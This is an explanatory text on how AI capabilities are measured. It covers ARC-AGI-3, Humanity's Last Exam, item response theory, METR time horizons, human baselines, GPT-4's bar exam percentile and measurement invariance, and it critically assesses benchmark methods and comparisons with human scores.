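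*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and the difference between inside and outside, so there is almost nothing a candidate could have studied beforehand.

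Ten members of the public tried each candidate game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they encountered it, and for many games six or more did. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100 percent of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

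Models get a different kind of score. If a strong but not exceptional human player needed h actions to complete a level and the model needed a, the model's score for that level is:

(h/a)²

A model that takes 20 actions on a level where the reference player took 10 scores 25 percent for that level. A person who finished every level but took more actions than the reference player would also score below 100 percent. Taking fewer actions than the reference player earns a small bonus, up to a limit. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more than early ones.

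When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 percent and the worst 0.1 percent. Comparing these scores with the "100 percent" for people exaggerates the difference, because the models' scores measure efficiency, while the figure for people is the share of games that at least one person solved. The gap was still large, since a model that completed only the introductory level of a five-level game, as efficiently as the reference player, would have scored 6.7 percent on that game.

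This result supported Davis's general point better than his own questions could. Models that scored near the top of MMLU, which includes questions on law and medicine, could barely start games that members of the public finished quickly. Anyone who had inferred from the exam scores that the models could handle easier tasks would have been wrong. But the games test whether a player can learn by exploring, whereas Davis had mostly written about missing knowledge of the everyday world.

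Part of the failure came from the way the models were connected to the games. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 percent with software from researchers at Duke University that helped it manage its record of earlier moves. On another, it scored zero with or without the software. The foundation took this as a reason to exclude specially designed software from its official results, since a good score might reflect the ingenuity of the software's designers.

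By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard set-up and 99.9 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's system, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 percent of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on the adapted set-up (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 percent for the same model on the standard set-up. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a standard score of 79 percent.

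In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep from one turn to the next. The adapted version preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect September result to this software. The same model gained 37 points from it, but nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the software contains strategies for the games. People also remember their earlier thinking as they play, so the adapted version is arguably closer to the conditions of the human test. The standard version is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same treatment.

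A task that was easy for people and nearly impossible for leading models in March was mostly within the models' reach by autumn. Davis had expected some of his own examples to become outdated, and wrote in 2015 that he wouldn't be very surprised if programs could answer his questions about time within ten years. Because a high exam score is poor evidence that a model can do easy tasks, and old failures are a poor guide to what it still can't do, developers have to test these tasks directly and keep testing them.

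### Questions chosen because models fail them

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI wanted Humanity's Last Exam to have questions at the frontier of expert knowledge. They judged difficulty mainly by testing questions on AI models. Specialists submitted questions through a website that ran each one on several leading models. It rejected a question with a written answer if any model got it right, but allowed one model to get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed, which expert reviewers then narrowed down to the final set.

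This selection guaranteed low scores at the start. A class would do terribly on an exam made up entirely of questions its best students had just got wrong, however much the class knew. GPT-4o and o1, which had helped to filter the questions, scored below 10 percent when the exam came out in January 2025. They scored above zero largely because a model can give different answers on different runs and the filter allowed some lucky guesses. Their scores gave almost no indication of how far they were from human experts.

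The questions were not filtered against later models, so those models' scores are more informative. Google reported 37.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 44.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later, both without web search or other tools. Some of that rise probably reflects real gains in knowledge and reasoning. Some may come from how the questions were chosen, because a new model with different, but not fewer, gaps will answer some of the questions the older models missed. Disputed answers in the key also make the top of the scale uncertain.

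The exam's developers also can't rank its questions by how hard they are for people, as Ayres could with words, because nobody has the training to sit the whole exam. One question, for example, asks for a translation of a Roman-era tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script, which a few specialists could do quickly and almost nobody else could do at all.

### Item response theory

The percentage of people who answer a question correctly depends on who those people are. "Judgment" is a hard word for second-graders and an easy one for their teachers. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker separately, on the same scale. A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as:

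P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a particular test-taker gets a particular question right. The test-taker's ability is θ (theta), and the question's difficulty is b. Statisticians often choose the scale so that the average ability is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the question's difficulty. The chance that someone with very low ability gets the question right, for instance by guessing, is c, which is often close to 0.25 when there are four options. The notation exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

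For a test-taker of ability θ = 1 and a question of average difficulty (b = 0), with a = 1 and c = 0.25, the exponential term is exp(−1), or about 0.37. Dividing 0.75 by 1.37 gives about 0.55, and adding the 0.25 for guessing gives a probability of a correct answer of about 0.80.

| Ability θ | Chance on an average question (b = 0) | Chance on a hard question (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 45% | 29% |
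| 1 | 80% | 45% |
| 3 | 96% | 80% |

Both questions in the table have the same discrimination (a = 1) and guessing parameter (c = 0.25), so every test-taker has a better chance on the easier one. This is a probabilistic version of the rule behind the Guttman scale. When all questions have the same discrimination and the guessing parameter is zero, the theory reduces to the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch.

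If questions differ in discrimination, which one is harder can depend on the test-taker's ability. For example, in a model that ignores guessing, one question might have a = 0.5 and b = 0, and another a = 2 and b = 0.5. A test-taker with ability −1 has a 38 percent chance on the first and a 5 percent chance on the second. At ability 2, the chances are 73 and 95 percent. The second question is therefore harder for the weaker test-taker and easier for the stronger one.

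Nobody can observe these values directly, so statisticians start with a table of who got which questions right and search for the abilities, difficulties and other values that would make those results most likely. Once they have done this for a large bank of questions, two people can answer different questions from it and still get results on the same scale. This removes one of the main drawbacks of Turing's oral examination, but only if enough people have already tried the questions.

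### How an adaptive test picks a question

A calibrated question bank lets a computer choose questions that suit each candidate. This is useful because easy questions reveal little about a strong candidate's ability. The digital SAT does this in a simple way: a student's results on the first part of a section determine whether the second part is easier or harder. In a fully adaptive test, the computer chooses again after every answer.

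It usually picks the question that offers the most statistical information about the candidate's ability. Without guessing, the information from one question is:

I = a²P(1 − P)

When a = 1, a question's information is largest at P = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A question that the candidate has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly gives only 0.09. The best question is therefore the one whose result is hardest to predict. If candidates can guess, the best question is slightly easier, because a right answer to a very hard question may just be luck.

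Suppose such a test uses questions with a = 1 and no guessing. At the start, the only information available is that candidates' abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the computer selects a question with difficulty 0. The candidate gets it right, and their most likely ability rises to 0.40. The computer then selects a question of about that difficulty. A wrong answer lowers the estimate to 0.07, while a right one would have raised it to 0.74. The next question has a difficulty close to the new estimate.

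The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The computer can stop the test once this error is small enough. Sixteen well-matched questions provide a total of 4, for a standard error of 0.5. Reaching the same standard error would take 45 questions that the test-taker has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly.

### Shorter benchmarks and Epoch's index

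The same savings appeal to AI developers, who may have to test dozens of versions of a model on thousands of questions. A small random sample of questions gives an imprecise score. If a model would score 70 percent on all of MMLU, its score on 60 random questions has a standard error of about 6 points. Researchers can get a better estimate from a carefully chosen short version by using data on how earlier models answered the remaining questions.

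In 2024 Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues used item response theory to build benchmarks of 100 questions each, called tinyBenchmarks. They fitted the theory's parameters to existing models' results and chose questions that each represented a larger group of similar ones. They could then use a new model's answers to 100 questions to estimate its score on all of MMLU to within about 2 points on average. The same year, Alex Kipnis and colleagues combined six benchmarks into one called metabench, which kept less than 3 percent of the original questions, and recovered the full scores with similarly small errors.

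Valentin Hofmann and colleagues went further in 2025 with Fluid Benchmarking, which selects each question according to the model's earlier answers, as an adaptive exam does for a person. On MMLU, it gave more valid and more stable results than random selection while using fifty times fewer questions. The method is particularly useful during training, when a developer repeatedly tests a model whose ability is changing.

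These methods work when a new model behaves like the ones used for calibration. A model with an unusual mixture of strengths could get a misleading estimate, because its answers to the omitted questions would be predicted from models that don't resemble it. A short version also can't support detailed conclusions, since sixty questions spread over MMLU's 57 subjects would leave about one for each. Adaptive methods also run out of suitable questions at the top of the scale. If every calibrating model got a question wrong, their results show that it is hard for them but not how hard.

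The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as one large question with its own difficulty and discrimination, and gives each AI model one ability score. Suppose model X has results on an easy benchmark and a medium one, while model Y has results on the medium one and a hard one. The medium benchmark connects the other two, so the index can place both models on one scale even if they share few results. This is useful because developers stop using old benchmarks once every model does well on them.

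Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The two-point gap between Astra and Fable is a tenth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

When Epoch calculates the index for software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164. Astra's score for mathematics is 170. A single ability score ranks Astra first, which is correct for mathematical work but probably wrong for programming. The overall ranking also depends on how many benchmarks of each kind go into the index, much as MMLU's ranking depends on its large number of law questions. The index also doesn't show what a model can do at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these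 later models, which are at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability in a more familiar unit by measuring a task's difficulty as the time people take to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent has an even chance of completing. The calculation ignores how long the agent itself takes, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work for an hour.

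*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. A program scores each result as a success or a failure. Typically about four software engineers attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. AI agents then tried the same tasks. Each model got around eight attempts at each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

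METR fits a curve to the results. If h is the model's time horizon and t is the human time for a task, the chance of success is:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This is the earlier formula without guessing. The logarithm of the horizon replaces ability, the logarithm of the human time replaces difficulty, and β replaces a. The logarithms are to base 2, so each doubling of the human time adds one unit of difficulty. If a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.6, it has a 50 percent chance of success on a one-hour task and a 23 percent chance on a four-hour one. Its chance is 80 percent on a task that takes people about 12 minutes.

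Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of around 110 minutes and estimated that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later.

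*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements for METR in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, had a horizon of about a working week by then, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if they doubled every seven months.

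The exact values are much less certain than the trend. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, since its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded at most of the tasks, and few were long enough to show where it began to fail. METR has since added longer tasks, but these are expensive to test on people, and their human completion times are more often estimated than measured. In the data Nguyen and Fithian analysed, experts estimated the times for 29 percent of all tasks because METR had no valid measurement.

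ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with different assumptions about human times. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, who would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded. Including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one engineer and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. A horizon of one 40-hour week could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

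None of these changes moved the doubling time by more than 10 percent. Because horizons double every 3.6 months, even a 2.3-fold error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only a little over four months. A bias could remain if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, whose times would make those tasks look too short. Correcting for this could change the trend itself.

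*How to game the METR plot*, an earlier criticism, argues that once METR assumes the logistic curve above, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the trend. The assumption does affect individual horizons, especially where there are few tasks. It is less convincing as an explanation of the trend, because later models did solve more of the tasks and, as Nguyen and Fithian note, METR doesn't use release dates when it fits the curves.

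Nguyen and Fithian tested another part of the assumption, that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They fitted a flexible curve instead of a straight line to the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted success on new tasks better than METR's did, and it moved some models' horizons outside METR's original confidence intervals.

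They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. When they rescaled the results, the graph was almost identical to METR's. So METR's chart may show fairly well how ability at these tasks has grown, even where its unit is misleading. The claim that one model is much better than another is safer than the claim that it can do exactly ten times as much human work.

The November update also included tasks that a program can't easily score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a week-long horizon on tasks with a clear right answer may therefore not have one on tasks that depend on judgment.

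### Too few models and too many abilities

Item response theory was designed for large groups of people. A testing agency can try out a question on thousands of candidates who had different teachers and have never met. Nguyen and Fithian had 26 AI models, many of them successive products of the same few companies, trained on much of the same text. Studies of older benchmarks can include thousands of models, but many of those are modified copies of a few originals. If all the models in a sample lack the same skill, the questions that need it will look extremely hard. If one company then adds training data for that skill, those questions become easy, while others ranked below them stay as hard as before.

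The theory also assumes that success depends on a single ability and a single difficulty. METR's data don't fit this assumption well. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, with the chance of success given by METR's curve, all of a model's attempts should have the same result in about 60 percent of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83 percent. A model with a supposed 50 percent chance on hour-long tasks tends to succeed nearly every time on some of them and fail nearly every time on others. The 50 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how the model will do on a particular hour-long task, and trying again after a failure will help less than the figure suggests.

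Adding more abilities to the statistical model, such as one for mathematics and one for programming, would capture some of these differences. But researchers would have to estimate each additional ability from the same small group of related models. A single scale can still be useful for following progress, since models that have improved at one thing have mostly improved at others too. It is least reliable for choosing between two models that are close together on the scale, such as Astra and Fable.

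Another problem with using people to set the difficulty is the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. This holds fairly well overall on METR's software tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR that found only a low correlation between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically useful tasks. A question about a long video may be easy, and a person can quickly see something in a short video that the model misses.

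METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because the models were poor at interpreting the screen. People who can program for an hour can also find the right button, so designers of a test for programmers would not think to measure the two skills separately. Psychometricians would describe this as a failure of measurement invariance between people and models, since a person and a model with the same overall ability can have very different chances of succeeding at the same task.

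## Comparing a model's score with human scores

Developers often report a model's exam result as a percentile, a grade level or a pass. A percentile or grade level compares the model's score with people's scores, while a pass compares it with a standard that examiners set for people. The same raw score can therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on the group or standard used, even if the questions and marking are faultless.

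### Percentiles, grade levels and passes

A percentile is the percentage of a reference group that scored lower. If 620 of 1,000 candidates score below 298 on an exam, a score of 298 is at the 62nd percentile. If the weakest 310 candidates had not taken the exam, 310 of the remaining 690 would have scored below 298, and the same score would be at the 45th percentile.

A grade level is the school year in which pupils typically earn a given score. On column L of Ayres's spelling list, third-graders averaged 73 percent and fourth-graders 88, so a child who scores 85 percent has a grade level of 3.8, four-fifths of the way from third to fourth grade. The UCLA team also expressed its programs' results as reading levels. A grade level describes performance on one test and doesn't mean the child or program has learned everything else taught by that point in school.

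The score needed to pass an exam can differ from place to place. Many American states use the same bar exam to license lawyers, but Fast Company Middle East reports that the minimum passing score ranges from 260 to 272 out of 400. A candidate who scores 265 passes in some states and fails in others.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Half of the exam's marks are for 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest are for six essays and two longer practical exercises. GPT-4 scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298.

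OpenAI explained in its technical report how it calculated most of GPT-4's exam percentiles, but not the one for the bar exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for a source. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so candidates rely on charts that Illinois released for its own, similar exam until 2019. The researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam wrote in a footnote that its score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. The Illinois chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

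Most people who take the exam in February are trying again after failing in July. In Illinois, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in February 2021 had taken it before. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile among July candidates.

July sittings include repeaters too, about 23 percent of candidates nationally, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's percentile among people taking the exam for the first time. Their average on the multiple-choice half was 143.8. Examiners scale the written half to have about the same average, which gives a total of 287.6. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and worked out its standard deviation from the pass rate:

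σ = (x − μ)/z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the pass mark's position relative to the average in standard deviations, calculated from the failure rate. For example, if 31 percent of candidates score below 270, z is about −0.5, and σ is −17.6/−0.5, or about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, higher than the scores of about 62 percent of first-time candidates.

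For a comparison with qualified lawyers, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. That takes out 31 of every 100 first-time candidates and leaves 69, of whom GPT-4 beats 31, or 45 percent. (The paper's abstract says 48th percentile, but its results give 45th.)

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
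| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The multiple-choice score is well supported. Martínez reran the questions 50 times and got an average of 75.6 percent correct, compared with 75.7 percent in the original experiment. But the score varied with the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5 percent when given detailed instructions and several worked examples. That difference of less than 9 points would move it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates, because so many of them score near the middle.

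The written score is much less certain. Official markers follow a detailed guide for each question and first practise on 30 sample essays until they agree. GPT-4's markers were lawyers, but they didn't report any training in marking bar exams or any use of an official guide. They compared its essays with good answers published by Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. At first, they also knew which essays the model had written, although they later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers. These problems could have made the score of 140 too high or too low.

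VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. His estimates for first-time candidates depend on assumptions, such as that scores follow a bell curve, but the 68th percentile comes directly from the July chart. That figure is enough to show that "top 10%" was a misleading description of GPT-4's rank among bar candidates in general.

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam is stronger. Its score was 26 points above the highest state threshold, so it would have failed in some state only if the markers had overrated its written work by more than 26 points. By any of these comparisons, GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5, which was at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates. Neither the pass nor the improvement shows that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job.

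### Who the humans are

Unlike the bar exam, which thousands of people take, many AI benchmarks have no real candidates, so their developers have to find or estimate a human score.

MMLU has two human scores for comparison, about 55 points apart. Hendrycks and colleagues found that online workers without special training scored 34.5 percent, and they estimated that experts would score about 89.8 percent. For the expert estimate, they used the 95th-percentile score where one was available for the source exam, such as about 87 percent for the US medical licensing exam. Where none was available, they made "an educated guess".

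The expert score of 89.8 percent on MMLU is an estimate, and no person or group ever achieved it. To match it in the way it was estimated, one person would need to be among the top 5 percent of candidates in medicine, law and dozens of other subjects. The closest human equivalent is a large team with a specialist for each subject. GPT-3's score of 43.9 percent in 2020 was above the online workers' score but less than half the expert estimate, so its developers could have described it as better than people or far worse.

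*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, 2026) reports that language models now score above 90 percent on MMLU. This is higher than the estimated score for human experts, but that estimate is too rough for a lead of one or two points to mean much. A claim that a model beats human experts on MMLU, such as Google's claim about Gemini, means only that the model beats this estimate.

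Even when people take the test, their scores depend on how researchers recruited them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well models and people could tell whether "they" refers to one person or several. Online workers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5 percent, and those who didn't scored 69.0. Local students with training in the subject scored 80.8. A model that scored 75 percent would therefore do better than both groups of online workers but worse than the students. The researchers suspected that the online workers had not taken "expertise" to mean linguistics, and judged them unsuitable for a comparison with student assistants.

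Some of the difference between groups may come from effort. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people online and found that their scores varied widely, often because some tried harder than others. The researchers gave each problem to 20 people and used the 80th-percentile score to represent an engaged person. They called the combined result "human" performance.

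Taking the 80th-percentile score on each problem removes careless answers, but the combined score can be higher than anyone in the sample achieved. Suppose 20 people take a test of ten problems marked right or wrong, and a different group of six solves each problem. The average person scores 30 percent. The 80th-percentile score on every problem is a correct answer, so the combined "human" score is 100 percent.

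*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* instead tested professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Even so, they succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Average adults would have succeeded far less often, but they would have been a strange comparison for a programming assistant.

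*AwarenessBench* (2026) tested 36 people, with 12 each from high schools, doctoral programmes and information technology jobs. Groups of 12 give imprecise averages. If scores in a group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the group's average is 10/√12, or about 3 points. The averages of two such groups could easily differ by 4 points through chance alone.

Human participants may also have had help from AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) collected its human baseline from 420 online fact-checkers, who spent about three minutes on each question. They could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely exclusively on AI. That is a realistic way to work in 2026, but the resulting score doesn't measure how well people do by themselves. *AwarenessBench* banned AI tools but allowed calculators and translation software, so the two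 studies' human scores measure different things.

A single human average is especially hard to interpret when people reasonably disagree. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) examined nine benchmarks that list one correct answer per question, on subjects such as moral reasoning, humour and other people's beliefs. The researchers gave 30 questions from each benchmark to a total of 117 people, who answered with sliders from 0 to 100 instead of picking an option. The researchers argue that benchmark developers should compare a model with the whole spread of human answers.

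For example, if 60 percent of people find each joke in a set funny and the answer key marks every joke "funny", the average person scores 60 percent, while a model that always answers "funny" scores 100 percent. The model has predicted the majority's view of every joke, but it would be odd to call it better than people at recognising humour, because the people who disagreed with the majority made no mistake.

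Readers can judge a human baseline only if developers describe it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. It also asks what resources participants could use and how their test differed from the model's. Developers who summarise human results differently from the model's, for example with an 80th percentile instead of an average, have to give a reason.

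### Sixty models and a 65 percent pass mark

A pass mark avoids some of these problems because no group of people has to take the test alongside the model. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) gave 60 models 30 sample exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies people who check software for faults. The 30 exams contained 1,171 questions, and the pass mark for each exam was 65 percent.

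A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash and the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 7, 2025 passed all 30 exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the undated GPT-5, a slightly updated form of the August version, each failed one exam, on software for the gambling industry.

| Model | Correct answers out of 1,171 | Gambling exam | Passed all 30 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,005 | 62.5% | No |
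| GPT-5 | 985 | 64.2% | No |
| GPT-5, August 2025 version | 983 | 67.5% | Yes |

Of these three models, only the one with the fewest correct answers passed every exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the gambling exam with 25 out of 40 marks, where the pass mark is 26.

GPT-5's failure is even less meaningful. Ul Haq and Cabot ran it three times on each exam, because its answers vary, and averaged the results. Its average of 64.2 percent corresponds to a total of 77 marks. Three failed runs could not have added up to 77, so GPT-5 must have passed at least once, which would have earned a person a certificate.

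Requiring a pass on every exam also makes luck more important. If a model had a 97 percent chance of passing each exam and the exams were independent, it would pass all 30 only about 40 percent of the time.

Exam boards accept this kind of arbitrariness because they have to decide who gets a certificate, and somebody will always be just below the line. A person choosing between two models can compare their scores without a pass mark. A pass is more useful as a rough minimum. IBM's small Granite 3.2 model passed none of the 30 exams, which is a clear warning about using it for work that requires the same knowledge.

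The comparison with certified people is also incomplete. The expert-level exams include essay questions, which Ul Haq and Cabot left out. A model could therefore pass the expert exams in this study without writing the essays that a human expert has to write.

They also tested whether the two most successful models could answer reworded questions. They picked questions that each model had answered correctly and made changes that kept the meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms, adding irrelevant sentences or reordering the options. In another version, they made all the listed options wrong and added "none of the above". GPT-5 answered 93.6 percent of the altered questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 91.5 percent correctly. The "none of the above" version caused 12 of GPT-5's 33 errors.

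Ul Haq and Cabot describe these results as a drop in performance. However, they used only questions the models had already answered correctly, so the scores could not rise, and GPT-5 could have made some of its errors even if it had answered the original questions again. The results are reasonable evidence against pure memorisation of the sample exams, which are available online, but weaker evidence that rewording caused the errors.

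All 60 models got the same 15 questions wrong. One question was about a typical input device for games, and the options were a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick. The correct option in the answer key is the touch screen. Someone who had taken the board's course might know that this was the expected answer, but someone who knew a lot about games could easily choose the joystick.

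### Measurement invariance

Even a large, well-chosen human sample leaves a more basic problem. A person and a model can get the same score for different reasons, so the score may not measure the same ability in both. Psychometricians have a formal way to describe this. Sühr and colleagues use a simple equation for the score on one item or test:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the observed score, and ξ is the trait the test is supposed to measure. The loading, λ, is how much the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept, α, is the expected score when the trait is at zero. The error, ε, covers everything else, including luck. This equation resembles the earlier X = T + E, but it separates the trait from the score, so the relationship between them can differ from one group to another.

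In 1993 the psychometrician William Meredith defined measurement invariance as the condition:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F is the distribution of scores, and g is a test-taker's group. Under this definition, test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chance of getting each score, whatever their group. One group can still have a higher average score, as long as it has more of the trait.

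Suppose scores on a multiple-choice test of legal reasoning follow X = 10 + 0.8ξ for people and X = 50 + 0.4ξ for models, where X is the score, ξ is legal reasoning ability, and errors average zero. The models' higher intercept might come from clues in the answer options that earn them marks regardless of how well they reason.

| Legal reasoning, ξ | Average score of people | Average score of models |
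|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 70 |
| 75 | 70 | 80 |

A score of 70 on this test reflects a reasoning ability of 75 in a person but only 50 in a model, so anyone who used the human norms would overrate the model. A 10-point rise in score also reflects a 12.5-point rise in ability for a person and a 25-point rise for a model.

If only the intercepts differed, a 10-point rise would mean the same thing in both groups, but the scores themselves wouldn't be comparable. Psychometricians call this weaker condition metric invariance.

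The trait values are known in the example, but in practice nobody can observe ξ directly. Statisticians instead give a group of people many related items and estimate the loadings from how the answers vary together. They repeat this with a second group and check whether the estimates match. This requires a population of test-takers in each group, and it isn't clear what a population of models would be. Some researchers treat one model as a population and sample its answers repeatedly.

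### Should human tests be used to describe models?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. In their view, a psychological test is similarly adjusted for a particular group of people, and its scores have no established meaning outside that group.

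Their worked example comes from the Big Five, a standard personality test that measures traits such as open-mindedness and extraversion. For one item, people rate how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness. With standardised scores, the square of the loading is the share of variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36 percent of the variation in answers to this item.

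The researchers then gave the test to GPT-4 100 times, with random variation in its answers. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, which explains only about 6 percent of the variation, and its loading on neuroticism was nearly the same, at 0.24. The item didn't clearly reflect any of the five traits in GPT-4, although it mainly reflects one in people.

This is evidence that the item failed to transfer, but the comparison is uneven. The human figure describes differences among 470 people, while the GPT-4 figure describes differences among 100 runs of the same model. One person who took the test 100 times might not reproduce the pattern found across a population either. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to some items, and the researchers had to drop 18 of the 60. They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, but add that earlier experiments didn't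 find measurement invariance either, even though they created variation in other ways, such as telling a model to answer as different characters.

They also criticize some studies for concluding that a model has a human-like personality because its average scores are close to people's. Human averages on the test's five-point scales are often near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample, and a program can score in that range without having a personality. For example, a program might answer "agree strongly" to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The first answer scores 5 for extraversion and the second scores 1, because agreeing that one is quiet counts against extraversion. The average is 3.

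These data all concern personality, and they don't directly show that ability tests fail in the same way. A personality item has no right answer, so its score means very little if it doesn't reflect the trait. Bar exam questions do have right answers, so we can say that GPT-4 answered about 76 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly even if the exam doesn't measure the same ability in people and models. But concluding that GPT-4 has the legal ability of a candidate at the 62nd percentile requires measurement invariance.

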